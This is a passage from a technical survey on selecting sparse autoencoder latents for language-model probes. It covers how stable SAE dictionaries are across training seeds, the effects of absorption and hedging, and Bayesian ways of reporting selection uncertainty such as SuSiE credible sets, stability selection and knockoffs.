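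None of these comparisons includes a spike-and-slab prior or SBR. Optimal sparse probing comes closest because it directly limits the number of nonzero weights, but Gurnee and colleagues applied it to neurons, and Baker applied it to an image model. The method also returns a single subset without estimating how probable other subsets are.

SBR is fast enough to include in the comparisons. Each step takes about 66 million multiplications, so ten steps on each of the 113 tasks would take minutes on a laptop. Extracting the activations would take most of the work, but the existing comparisons already required it.

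## Whether the dictionary contains a stable set of features to select

The comparisons of selection methods treated the SAE's dictionary as fixed, and a PIP is also conditional on the columns of X. Those columns depend on the random weights that SAE training starts from, so a second run with different starting weights produces a partly different set.

### Training the same SAE twice

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed for the initial weights. The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they paired the latents of two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both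 runs paired it with the same latent, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 each time.

Two SAEs with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of them. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42%. The unmatched share fell slowly as more SAEs were trained, and with nine seeds about 35% of latents still had no match in any of the other eight dictionaries. Many of the unmatched latents looked meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and the closest latent in the second SAE was unrelated to them.

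Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. For TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, they found an average cosine similarity of about 0.80 between paired decoder directions, ignoring sign. TopK SAEs keep only the k largest activations for each token.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. An average similarity of 0.80 can include many poorly matched pairs. In one of Song and colleagues' comparisons, 83% of pairs had a similarity above 0.58, but 8% were below 0.34. Song and colleagues also selected the training settings that gave the highest consistency and compared only decoder directions. Their dictionaries were also smaller, and Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as the dictionary gets wider.

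A latent's chance of reappearing depends heavily on how often it is active. In Song and colleagues' data, the average similarity was 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most common. A latent active throughout most French passages therefore has a good chance of reappearing, while one for a rare legal phrase may not reappear. These studies measured whole dictionaries, so it seems to be an open question how often the latents selected by a sparse probe would reappear.

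Probe accuracy can't show whether the dictionary contains a stable set of features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on 5 to 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million. One-latent probes were about as accurate with the SAEs trained on less data as with the reference, and sometimes more accurate. Yet only 2% of latents strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million.

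### What changes between runs

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's own. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

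Stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%. To compensate for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings 39% of the time for unstable latents and 11% of the time for stable ones. The descriptions of stable latents more often involved phrases or grammatical constructions.

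The unstable latents rarely reappear individually, but as a group they span a similar low-dimensional subspace in every run, so they are not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen in a small simulation, using activations generated from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a shared two-dimensional plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Each SAE had learned a different set of directions within the plane.

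If a label depends on a position within such a plane, probes on two SAEs can make similar predictions using entirely different latents. The selected latents can have high PIPs in both probes, because they are the best ones available in each dictionary.

The design of the SAE affects stability as well. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same GPT-2 layer:

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
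|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with l1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The l1-penalised SAE is by far the most stable, but it reconstructs the activations less well. Paulo and Belrose also found l1-penalised SAEs more stable than TopK ones, whereas Song and colleagues found the reverse. This may be partly because Song and colleagues' measure averages over every latent, and their l1-penalised SAEs had many rarely active latents that matched poorly. Longer training reduces instability, but about 8% of the TopK latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

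### Splitting

Retraining shows which latents vary by chance, but not whether a latent corresponds to one concept. Several known effects of SAE training interfere with that correspondence.

In the simplest case, called splitting, a wider dictionary replaces one general latent with several specific ones, such as separate latents for lowercase and capital L. Chanin and colleagues detected splitting by increasing k one latent at a time and looking for a jump of more than 0.03 in the probe's F1 score.

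A moderate split only makes the correct support larger, as it does for the letter L, but a fine split can make the search miss the concept. Suppose 500 of 1,000 texts are French, and the dictionary has no general French latent, only 40 latents for French texts on 40 equally common topics. Each latent is active on 12 or 13 texts and has a |z| of about 3.6, below the threshold of 4.0 that applies when the prior expects five latents among 16,384. Single best replacement would return the empty support, although the 40 latents together identify French perfectly.

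Near-duplicates could arise when an SAE has more latents than there are features to learn. Song and colleagues simulated 80 features and trained SAEs with 160 latents. The latents matched the true features well, with an average similarity of 0.95, but two runs matched each other less well, at 0.77. Several latents could match one feature well, and different runs learned different ones. Song and colleagues expect the same to happen for common concepts in language models, because an SAE devotes a disproportionate share of its latents to them.

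Near-duplicate latents seem rare in real dictionaries, whether judged by their activations or their directions. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) compared each stable latent's activations on ordinary text with those of its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary, and found a median correlation of at most 0.03.

### Absorption

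Absorption leaves a general latent inactive on some of the tokens it should cover. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that is active on most tokens starting with S and identifies them with an F1 score of 0.81. It is inactive on the token "short", where a latent specific to that word is active instead. The decoder direction of the "short" latent contains a small component of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating the "short" latent made the model much worse at naming the word's first letter, but ablating it had no significant effect once they had removed that component from it.

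This arrangement lowers the sparsity penalty. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE with accurate latents for both "short" and "starts with S" would activate both on that word. If the SAE instead adds the general direction to the specific latent and silences the general one on "short", it gets the same reconstruction with one active latent. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries.

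They also reproduced it with four simulated features. The first was active in 25% of samples, and the second was active in 5%, only ever together with the first. The SAE learned a general latent for the 20% of samples where the first feature was active without the second, and a specific latent for the 5% where both were active. In a probe for the first feature, the general latent alone would explain 75% of the label's variance, and adding the specific latent would explain the rest. The regression's correct support therefore contains two latents, although the label depends on one feature.

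With real words, most of the gaps would go unnoticed. If "short" occurs once among 1,000 labelled tokens, adding its latent improves the fit too little to justify the penalty. The general latent would have a PIP near 1, so someone could reasonably but wrongly conclude that it is active on every word starting with S. Ablating the general latent would leave the model's ability to spell "short" intact.

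### Hedging

Absorption requires a latent for each of the two features. If the dictionary is too narrow for that, the SAE may merge them. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this hedging in *Feature Hedging*. They trained an SAE with a single latent on two simulated features. The first was active in 25% of samples, and the second was active in a fifth of those samples and no others.

Ideally, the latent would represent only the first feature, but it also included a component of the second, about a quarter as large as that of the first. This lowers the reconstruction loss, because rebuilding both features imperfectly gives a smaller error than missing one completely. When the second feature was less common in the presence of the first, the latent included a negative component of it. When the two were independent, the latent represented the first feature correctly.

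We can calculate the effect on a probe if we ignore the SAE's biases. An accurate latent for the first feature would explain 16% of the variance of a label for the second, because the two features occur together. The merged latent explains 25%, because it is more active when both are present. It also explains 99% of the variance of a label for the first feature. The same latent would therefore be the best choice for both labels, and it would have a high PIP for the second label because no better column is available.

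To measure hedging in Gemma 2 2B, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso took trained SAEs, added 64 latents and continued training. If an old latent contains part of a feature that gets its own latent, the old latent's direction should shift along the new latent's direction. They found more of this shift than chance would produce at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, and far more at widths of 4,096 and below. A wider dictionary therefore reduces hedging but tends to increase absorption, so width alone can't solve both problems.

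### The wrong number of active latents

Even a dictionary with enough latents can mix features if the SAE allows too few latents to be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, simulated 50 correlated features, of which 11 were active on average. SAEs with 11 active latents recovered the features. With five active latents, every latent was a mixture of correlated features. With 18, some latents were mixtures, but many were still correct.

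The SAE with five active latents had a lower mean squared error (2.73) than a dictionary of the true features that was also limited to five active latents (4.88). In a smaller simulation, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training from the true features with the limit set slightly too low, and training moved the latents away from those features. More data or a better optimiser would not fix this, because the wrong dictionary scores better on the training objective.

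Because of this mixing, no single column in the regression measures the concept. A probe may need extra latents to cancel the unwanted components of the first one, so the size of the support no longer indicates how many concepts matter. Negative components are even harder to interpret. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that includes a negative Harry Potter component because the two rarely occur together.

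On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, sparse probes performed best with about 200 active latents per token, but many public SAEs have fewer than 100. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with different seeds shared fewer latents as k, the number of active latents per token, increased. Gerasimov and colleagues also found this. Raising k could therefore make the latents less reproducible, so the best dictionary for probing may not be the most stable one.

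### A dictionary with a known answer

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) compares latents with the true features in a simulation with 16,384 known features, each with its own direction in a 768-dimensional space. Of these, 10,880 belong to hierarchies, where a specific feature can be active only if its more general parent is. Features also have random correlations, and some are far more common than others.

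They recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents, because language models probably also have more features than any SAE has latents. They then match each latent to the true feature with the most similar direction and measure how well the latent's activity predicts that feature's activity. The best SAE design reached an average F1 score of about 0.88, while logistic regressions on the full activation vectors reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features.

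This gap resembles the one Kantamneni and colleagues found between latents and dense probes, but here every feature is a linear direction by construction. SAEs can therefore fall short even when their main assumption is true. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap for probing, because the regressions used labels and tuned a decision threshold for each feature, while a latent counted as active whenever its value was above zero. A sparse probe could also tune its threshold and combine several latents.

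Increasing the correlations between features improved most SAEs' reconstruction but slightly reduced how well their latents identified features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to latents that mix correlated features. However, the correlations were small. Their recipe implies a typical correlation between two features of about 0.05 in the standard version and about 0.08 at the strongest setting they tried. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about pairs with a correlation of 0.9, although the hierarchies do create stronger dependence.

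The benchmark would also be a good test for PIPs. One could use a true feature as the label and the SAE's latents as columns, then check whether the latents with high PIPs match the feature. With 4,096 latents, at most a quarter of the features can have a latent of their own. For the rest, a spike-and-slab regression would still assign PIPs to latents correlated with the label, and some could be close to 1. The earlier calibration test would not detect this problem because it generates labels from the latents themselves.

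### What instability implies about single latents

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses. On this view, the question of which latent carries the information about French is about one dictionary. Song and colleagues respond that good design and training can make dictionaries much more consistent, so instability is a problem to reduce rather than a reason to give up on single latents.

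In support, they cite a theorem under which two TopK SAEs must learn the same dictionary if reconstruction is nearly perfect and the set of activations is sufficiently varied. For 16,384 latents with 64 active, that set would contain about 10³⁶³ vectors. The requirement is sufficient but not necessary. In a simulation with 16 features, their SAEs recovered the features well from 50,000 samples, though the theorem would require 940,800. Real dictionaries may therefore be consistent without meeting the condition, but then the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

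Gerasimov and colleagues take a middle position, treating stable latents as meaningful individually and unstable ones as meaningful only as a group. In the conference abstract of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, they recommend stability as a "practical faithfulness filter and null check". The null check has good support, because when they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, even though automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well.

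The case for using stability to filter for faithfulness is weaker. Delisle and Tan found that in GPT-2 and several other models, the latents with the largest ablation effects can be the least stable. In those models, one direction accounts for nearly all the variance of the activations, and each SAE rebuilds it from a different combination of latents. With that direction removed before training, the share of the top 50 latents that reappeared rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. A stability filter applied to the original SAEs would have discarded many of the latents that the reconstruction depended on most. The Gemma 2 models were much less affected.

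Stability also can't reveal an error that occurs in every run. If the training objective favours a mixture of two correlated features, SAEs with different seeds may all learn the same mixture. Absorption could recur in the same way. Agreement between seeds is therefore good evidence that a latent isn't an accident of initialisation, but much weaker evidence that it represents one concept.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as the same latent. Lim and colleagues found that stable latents and their matches in other SAEs were active on largely the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, so latents with similar directions usually behave similarly. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes a stricter check, which compares how ablating each of the two latents changes the model's output.

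### Including the dictionary in the uncertainty

Replacing a latent with a close match from another SAE can change the PIP considerably. Suppose a label depends on one latent with z = 5 and a PIP of 0.72, as in the earlier example with a slab variance equal to the noise variance. If its match in another SAE has a correlation of 0.90 with it, we would expect the match to have a z of about 4.5 and a PIP of only 0.19. If the first latent had z = 10 instead, both PIPs would be close to 1. PIPs in the middle of the range are therefore the most sensitive to the choice of dictionary.

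To measure this, one could train M SAEs with different seeds, compute their activations on the same labelled texts and run the same selection on each. After matching latents across the dictionaries, the average PIP of a latent c is

(1/M) × Σ P(c belongs to the support | y, Xₘ)

where Xₘ contains the activations from SAE m, and the term is zero if that SAE has no match for c.

Suppose a latent has a match in six of ten SAEs, with a PIP of 0.95 in each. Its average PIP across all ten is 0.57, counting the four without a match as zero. A yes-or-no outcome with this probability has a variance of 0.57 × 0.43 = 0.245. Of this, 0.217 (88%) comes from differences between the dictionaries, which can't be measured with a single SAE, and 0.029 comes from uncertainty within them.

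The average alone is ambiguous, because a latent that appears in every SAE with a PIP of 0.57 would have the same average. It is better to report separately how often the latent appears and its PIP when it does. Ten SAEs also give only a rough estimate of how often it appears, since a share of six in ten has a standard error of about 0.15.

Weighting the dictionaries equally is appropriate for estimating what another training run would show. A full Bayesian average would instead weight each dictionary by how probable it makes the labels. This is reasonable for prediction, but a dictionary that by chance contains one excellent latent could get nearly all the weight, and the average would again depend on a single training run.

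Another option is to put the latents of all M SAEs into one regression, but matching latents would then split their inclusion probability, as copies do. Gerasimov and colleagues removed near-copies from such a pool, kept the latents most likely to reappear and briefly trained a new SAE from them. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Selecting from this dictionary would make the result more reproducible but could exclude an unstable latent that matters for the label. For example, a label that depends on a particular substring might need a kind of latent that tends to be unstable.

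SAEs from short training runs are a poor substitute for fully trained ones. The SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues trained on 5 million tokens supported accurate probes but shared few latents with the reference SAE, so they would make a latent look less reproducible than it is. Released SAEs may not be independent of each other. The Gemma Scope team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in that collection started from the same random seed.

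When retraining takes too much compute, a single run can still give some indication of which latents are stable. Lim and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish stable from unstable latents using six simple statistics, such as how often a latent is active and how similar it is to its nearest neighbours. It ranked a random stable latent above a random unstable one 87% of the time. Unexpectedly, latents in crowded parts of the dictionary were more stable than isolated ones. The classifier's score could be reported beside a PIP as a warning. Using it to raise or lower θ for each latent would be harder to justify, since a stable latent isn't necessarily more likely to be relevant to a given label.

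Retraining with new seeds still understates the uncertainty. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept the training data and its order fixed, which probably makes the SAEs more alike. SAEs trained with different seeds also share the biases created by the chosen width and sparsity. Refitting with a few different widths and numbers of active latents would expose some of these biases, because absorption and hedging change with width and sparsity. If the selected latents differ across all these SAEs but the probes' predictions on new texts agree, the information about the label is still robust.

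## How to report uncertainty about a selected subset

With 16,384 latents there are 2^16,384 possible supports, so nobody can report the whole posterior. *Expressing and visualizing model uncertainty in Bayesian variable selection* (2024) lists the PIPs, the most probable support, and the median probability model as the usual summaries. All three can hide that some latents are alternatives to one another.

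### Pairs, groups and lists of supports

Suppose latents A and B both have a PIP of 0.5. At least three very different situations could produce these numbers:

| Relationship | P(both belong) | P(at least one belongs) | P(A belongs) if B does | P(A belongs) if B doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unrelated | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Useful only together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

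The evidence that one of the two matters is overwhelming in the top row, but in the bottom row there is an even chance that neither does. Ghosh and Ghattas attribute the problem to the posterior, which can have several separate peaks when predictors are strongly correlated. A PIP averages over those peaks.

*BayesVarSel* (2016) describes an R package that calculates all the quantities in the table's columns. The package also divides the joint inclusion probability of two predictors by the probability that at least one of them belongs in the model, and by the probability that exactly one does. In the paper's example with US crime data, police spending in two successive years has a joint inclusion probability of 0.22. That number is hard to interpret without the PIPs. If both PIPs were 0.6, independent inclusion would give a joint probability of 0.36, so 0.22 would suggest that the two predictors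 are substitutes. If both were 0.3, independent inclusion would give only 0.09, so 0.22 would suggest that they belong together.

Economists who study growth have the same difficulty with correlated explanations. One of their jointness measures is the logarithm of the ratio of two variables' joint inclusion probability to the product of their PIPs. It is negative for substitutes and positive for complements. Stata's *bmastats jointness* command calculates measures of this kind.

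A dictionary of 16,384 latents has 134 million pairs, so in practice one would check only latents whose PIP is above, say, 0.05. Pairs are also an awkward way to describe larger groups. If four latents are interchangeable, all six joint probabilities are near zero, and the reader has to work out that the four PIPs add up to the probability that at least one of the latents belongs. It is easier to report that probability directly, estimated as the share of posterior samples whose support contains at least one member of the group.

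A list of the most probable supports with their weights shows which latents replace each other, but it quickly becomes too long. In the earlier example, five latents each had three near-copies, which gave 1,024 near-tied supports. A Cartesian credible set shortens the list by dividing the predictors into blocks and giving the plausible options for each block, which reduces the 1,024 supports to five short lists.

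### The sum of single effects

Clustering latents into groups by correlation beforehand requires an arbitrary cut-off, and the clusters may not match the uncertainty that remains given the labels. Wang and colleagues designed the sum of single effects model (SuSiE) to find the groups as part of the regression.

Its building block is a regression in which exactly one of the p latents has a nonzero weight. The probability that it is latent j is

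αⱼ = πⱼBⱼ / (π₁B₁ + … + πₚBₚ)

where πⱼ is the prior probability, usually 1/p, and Bⱼ is the Bayes factor for latent j alone against no latent at all. This takes only p one-variable regressions. With standardised columns, the penalty for a wide slab is the same for every latent and cancels, so αⱼ is proportional to exp(½zⱼ² · v/(1 + v)). The slab's width therefore has little influence on which latent is chosen. To build a 95% credible set, one sorts the latents by αⱼ and adds them in order until their probabilities sum to at least 0.95.

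SuSiE writes the full weight vector as a sum of L such effects, each with its own probabilities. The fitting algorithm, iterative Bayesian stepwise selection, works as follows:

1. Set the predictions of all L effects to zero.
2. For one effect, subtract the current predictions of the other effects from the labels.
3. Fit the one-latent regression to what remains, which gives new values of αⱼ for this effect.
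4. Update the effect's predictions, using αⱼ times the estimated weight for each latent.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every effect in turn until the results stop changing.

Suppose latents 1 and 2 are identical, latents 3 and 4 are identical, and the label depends on latents 1 and 4. Forward selection would pick one latent from each pair arbitrarily. With enough data, SuSiE gives latents 1 and 2 probabilities of 0.5 each in one effect, and latents 3 and 4 the same in another. The resulting sets are {1, 2} and {3, 4}. All four PIPs are also 0.5, but they alone don't show which latents are alternatives to each other.

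SuSiE approximates the posterior, as do the variational methods that settle on one of two copies. It treats the L effects as independent, but exactly one latent is active within each effect, so the probabilities of competing latents must sum to one. Wang and colleagues prove that two identical columns with equal prior probabilities get identical results after every iteration.

The algorithm also revises its early choices. In one of their simulations with 1,000 genetic variants, the variant most strongly associated with the outcome had no effect of its own but was correlated with both variants that did. This resembles the earlier example of a Romance-language latent that hides a French and a Spanish one. After one iteration, SuSiE's credible set contained this misleading variant. After ten iterations, there were two credible sets, one with three variants and one with 37. Each included one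 of the two variants with an effect, and the misleading variant was in neither.

SuSiE needs a value for L, but setting it too high does little harm. Once the real effects are accounted for, the surplus effects spread their probability over a large fraction of the candidates. To remove the resulting sets, Wang and colleagues discard any set with a purity below 0.5, where purity is the smallest absolute correlation between any two members. The exact threshold made little difference in their data, since most sets had a purity above 0.95 or below 0.05.

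The filter matters because the model assumes that every effect exists. If the labels were pure noise, any set that passed the filter would be wrong, whatever its stated level. A latent outside every set may still have an effect that is too weak to produce a small set.

Each update changes only one effect, so the algorithm can get stuck, much like SBR. Wang and colleagues constructed a series whose mean jumps and soon returns to its old level. Adding either change alone makes the fit worse, and SuSiE found neither. When they started it from the correct answer, it kept both changes and reached a much better objective value (−148.2 instead of −181.8). They suggest starting from the result of the lasso or a best-subset search, so SBR's result would be a sensible starting point.

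SuSiE should be fast enough. With 1,000 observations, 50,000 predictors and four true effects, it took 43 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for a cross-validated lasso. *Computationally efficient segmentation for non-stationary time series with oscillatory patterns* (Bianco and Cappello, 2026) uses SuSiE outside genetics, to choose among closely spaced frequencies whose sine waves are highly correlated.

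### Yes-or-no labels

For a logistic probe, step 3 requires a different one-latent regression. Yang, Tayeb and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Variable Selection in a Cox Proportional Hazards Model*, made this change for survival times, and they note that the same approach could easily be adapted to logistic regression. The other effects' predictions enter as a fixed offset instead of being subtracted from the labels. The Bayes factor no longer has a closed form, so they approximate it by

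B ≈ ℓ(b̂)/ℓ(0) × √(s²/(s² + σᵦ²)) × exp(−½z² · s²/(s² + σᵦ²))

Here ℓ(b̂) is the likelihood at the best weight b̂, ℓ(0) is the likelihood at a weight of zero, s is the standard error of b̂, and z = b̂/s. The square root penalizes a wide slab.

If a latent separates the classes perfectly, b̂ is infinite and the approximation fails. One would then have to integrate over the weight numerically, which is easy for a single weight. Wang and colleagues point out a harder problem: it isn't obvious what objective the modified algorithm optimises. The algorithm's credible sets would need a calibration test on simulated yes-or-no labels.

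### Credible sets tested in genetics

Fine-mapping is the best available test of credible sets, because neighbouring genetic variants are often nearly interchangeable. Wang and colleagues took real genotypes from 574 people and simulated outcomes from one to five variants out of 1,000. A typical variant had a correlation above 0.9 with eight others. The variants together explained between 5% and 40% of the outcome's variance. For 95% credible sets, the averages were:

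| True variants | Sets that contain a true variant | True variants in some set | Median set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99% | 3 |
| 2 | 95% | 67% | 4 |
| 3 | 93% | 52% | 6 |
| 4 | 92% | 45% | 6 |
| 5 | 90% | 37% | 7 |

The sets remain small and roughly calibrated, though slightly overconfident with more variants. Many true variants go undetected, partly because the explained variance is divided among more of them. A method that tests clusters in a hierarchy did worse, and its clusters had a median size of 54 with five true variants. If the hierarchy pairs variants 2 and 3, the method can never report that the effect comes from variant 1 or 2.

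These outcomes came from a sparse model like the one SuSiE assumes, but real traits do not. Cui, Elzur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving fine-mapping by modeling infinitesimal effects*, analysed ten traits in 366,194 UK Biobank participants, then repeated the analysis on a random 100,000 of them. They counted a variant as failing to replicate if its PIP was above 0.9 in the smaller sample but below 0.1 in the full sample. If the model were right, about 1.8% of SuSiE's high-PIP variants should have been false, but 15% failed to replicate. For FINEMAP, another Bayesian method, the figures were 2.0% and 12%.

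A variant could also fail this test because the analysis of the full sample was wrong. But the variants that failed were found less often than those that replicated in parts of the genome with a known function, so many of them were probably false positives.

Cui and colleagues then simulated several possible causes of miscalibration. Adding many small effects caused it. When these effects accounted for 75% of the genetic contribution, only about 80% of variants with a PIP of at least 0.9 were causal, compared with an expected 97%. Population structure, where ancestry is related to both the genes and the trait, also caused miscalibration if the preceding analysis did not correct for it well. Errors in the genotypes, missing causal variants and a realistic distribution of effect sizes did not affect calibration.

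Their remedy, SuSiE-inf, gives every variant a small random effect in addition to the sparse ones:

y = X(β + α) + e

The entries of α are normal with variance τ², which the method estimates, and β remains sparse. A variant now has to stand out against a background of small effects. SuSiE-inf produced 42% fewer credible sets and had a much lower replication failure rate, though still above the rate in ideal simulations. It did not solve the problem of uncorrected population structure.

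A probe has a similar weakness if a label depends on a few strong latents and hundreds of weak ones. This seems likely for many properties, since Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes generally improved as they used more latents. SuSiE-inf would be practical here, because with 1,000 texts the background term needs only a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix. Researchers could also copy the replication test by fitting a probe for each task on a quarter of the texts and then on all of them. One task has too few high-PIP latents for a reliable failure rate, but a collection of 113 tasks might have several hundred. A background term wouldn't correct the counterpart of population structure, which arises if, for example, the French texts come mostly from one source.

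Later studies found other ways PIPs can fail. *FINEMAP-miss* reports severe miscalibration when researchers pool studies that did not all measure the same variants, and largely corrects it by imputing the missing results. *Fast and flexible joint fine-mapping of multiple traits* tested a method that assumes independent traits on correlated ones, and 13% of the variants it gave a PIP above 0.95 were false positives. Credible sets can also need manual attention. *Proteogenomic links to human metabolic diseases* found that SuSiE sometimes returned overlapping sets, and reduced L until the overlap disappeared.

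Some newer methods model more of the background. *Genome-wide fine-mapping improves identification of causal variants* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses the whole genome together instead of one region at a time, and reports better error control and replication than existing methods. *SuSiE 2.0* (McCreight, Cho and colleagues, 2025) adds an extension called SuSiE-ash. The Stephens Lab software guide, *Fine-mapping with SuSiE-ash and SuSiE-inf*, demonstrates both extensions on 5,000 simulated genetic variants with three large effects, five moderate ones and 15 small ones.

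### How latents differ from genetic variants

Genetic variants close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, so geneticists can usually analyse one region at a time and expect few effects in it. Latents have no such order, so a probe needs a single regression on all of them, and a credible set may split or grow when the texts change. Moderate correlations may be more common among latents than among variants, in which case the purity threshold would matter more.

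The members of a credible set are alternatives, and the regression needs only one of them. Grouping latents by the similarity of their decoder directions serves a different purpose, because similar latents can be useful together. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) starts from the latents that best separate two kinds of text and adds their nearest neighbours by direction. Adding these neighbours, which often had low scores of their own, usually made steering more effective. In one test on Llama 2 7B, the success rate at making text less toxic rose from 80.8% to 85.3%.

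Latents also form hierarchies. Absorption can stop a general French latent from firing on some French text, where more specific latents fire instead. SuSiE could then correctly return several sets for one concept, so the number of sets can differ from the number of concepts.

A group may also contain several true latents. If two latents that both matter have a correlation of 0.95, only about a tenth of the second one's variance is independent of the first, so a small sample may produce one set for both. That set is still correct, because it only has to contain at least one true latent. The others in it may also matter.

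If a genetic study doesn't measure the causal variant, the analysis usually selects a close neighbour instead. Similarly, if a dictionary has no good match for the concept behind a label, a 95% credible set contains, at best, the most informative latents available.

### Stability selection

Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann introduced stability selection in 2010 to test how much a selection depends on the particular sample. One runs a selection method, such as SBR, on many random halves of the texts and records how often it selects each latent. The final selection consists of the latents whose selection frequency exceeds a threshold, often between 60% and 90%.

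The method comes with a bound on errors. If each run selects q latents on average and the threshold is π, the expected number of irrelevant latents in the final selection is at most

q² / ((2π − 1)p)

With ten latents per run, a threshold of 75% and 16,384 candidates, the bound is 0.012. But it assumes that every irrelevant latent is equally likely to be selected, which is false if some are near-copies of relevant ones.

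A latent's selection frequency depends on the smaller sample used in each run as well as on the evidence, so it is not the probability that the latent is relevant. The latent with z = 5 in 1,000 texts had a PIP of 0.72. When SBR is run on half of the texts, that latent's z averages 3.5 and passes the threshold of 4.0 in only about a quarter of the runs.

Near-identical latents split the selection frequency among themselves. If four latents each have a z of about 7 and a correlation of 0.98 with one another, SBR would select one of them in about 92% of the runs but each in only about 23%, so none would reach the threshold. Exact copies are worse because SBR breaks ties by column order, so the same copy could appear in every run in which the group is selected and look perfectly stable. Shuffling the columns before each run would expose the tie, and counting how often SBR selects any member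 of the group would show that the group is stable.

### Knockoffs

Knockoffs, the method that Enkhbayar applied to SAE latents, control the share of false discoveries. The synthetic copies must not depend on the labels, and swapping a latent with its copy must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. One then fits a model to the latents and their knockoffs together and calculates a score Wⱼ, for example the absolute weight of latent j minus that of its knockoff. For an irrelevant latent, Wⱼ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative scores therefore indicates how many of the large positive ones are due to chance. To keep false discoveries to a share q, the method uses the smallest threshold t for which

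(1 + number of Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number of Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q

and selects the latents with Wⱼ ≥ t. The expected share of false discoveries is then at most q, whatever the relationship between the labels and the latents. The user needs to know the distribution of the latents but doesn't need a correct regression model or a prior on the weights.

The formula's numerator is at least 1, so with q = 0.1 the method must select at least ten latents or none. If the probe is very sparse and only five latents matter, the method will usually select none, however strong the evidence is. Enkhbayar's 129 selections were well above this minimum.

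Duplicates cause a deeper problem because, under knockoffs, a latent is relevant only if it carries information about the label that the other latents don't. Neither of two exact copies does, so selecting either is a false discovery by definition. If two latents have a correlation of 0.99, each knockoff must typically have a correlation of about 0.98 with its original, which makes the scores close to zero. Wang and colleagues point out that controlling false discoveries among individual variables with knockoffs or stability selection leads to no discoveries in such cases.

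Some newer knockoff methods test groups of variables, and their guarantee holds even when the variables are highly correlated. Wang and colleagues report that in genetics these groups tend to be larger than SuSiE's credible sets. Cui and colleagues consider the two approaches complementary. Bayesian methods can identify small groups because they rely on strong assumptions about the effects, but their probabilities are less reliable when those assumptions fail. Knockoffs avoid most of those assumptions but have less power. For a probe, it would be reasonable to use SuSiE for the main result and group knockoffs to check the larger groups.

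### Stating the prior

A reader needs the prior settings to interpret a PIP. Steel (2019), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, warns that posterior model probabilities are typically quite sensitive to the prior and that this sensitivity does not vanish as the sample grows.

Feldkircher, Prostmaier and colleagues (2026), in *Which Text Matters*, used a spike-and-slab model to relate 45 measures of the European Central Bank's language to inflation forecasts. They follow good practice by stating the prior on the inclusion rate, the spike and slab settings, the number of chains and the convergence test. Each term has a prior inclusion probability of one half, so a posterior inclusion probability (PIP) below 0.5 is evidence against including that term. If five of 16,384 latents are expected to be included, however, a PIP of only 0.05 means that the labels have raised the odds of inclusion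 about 170-fold.

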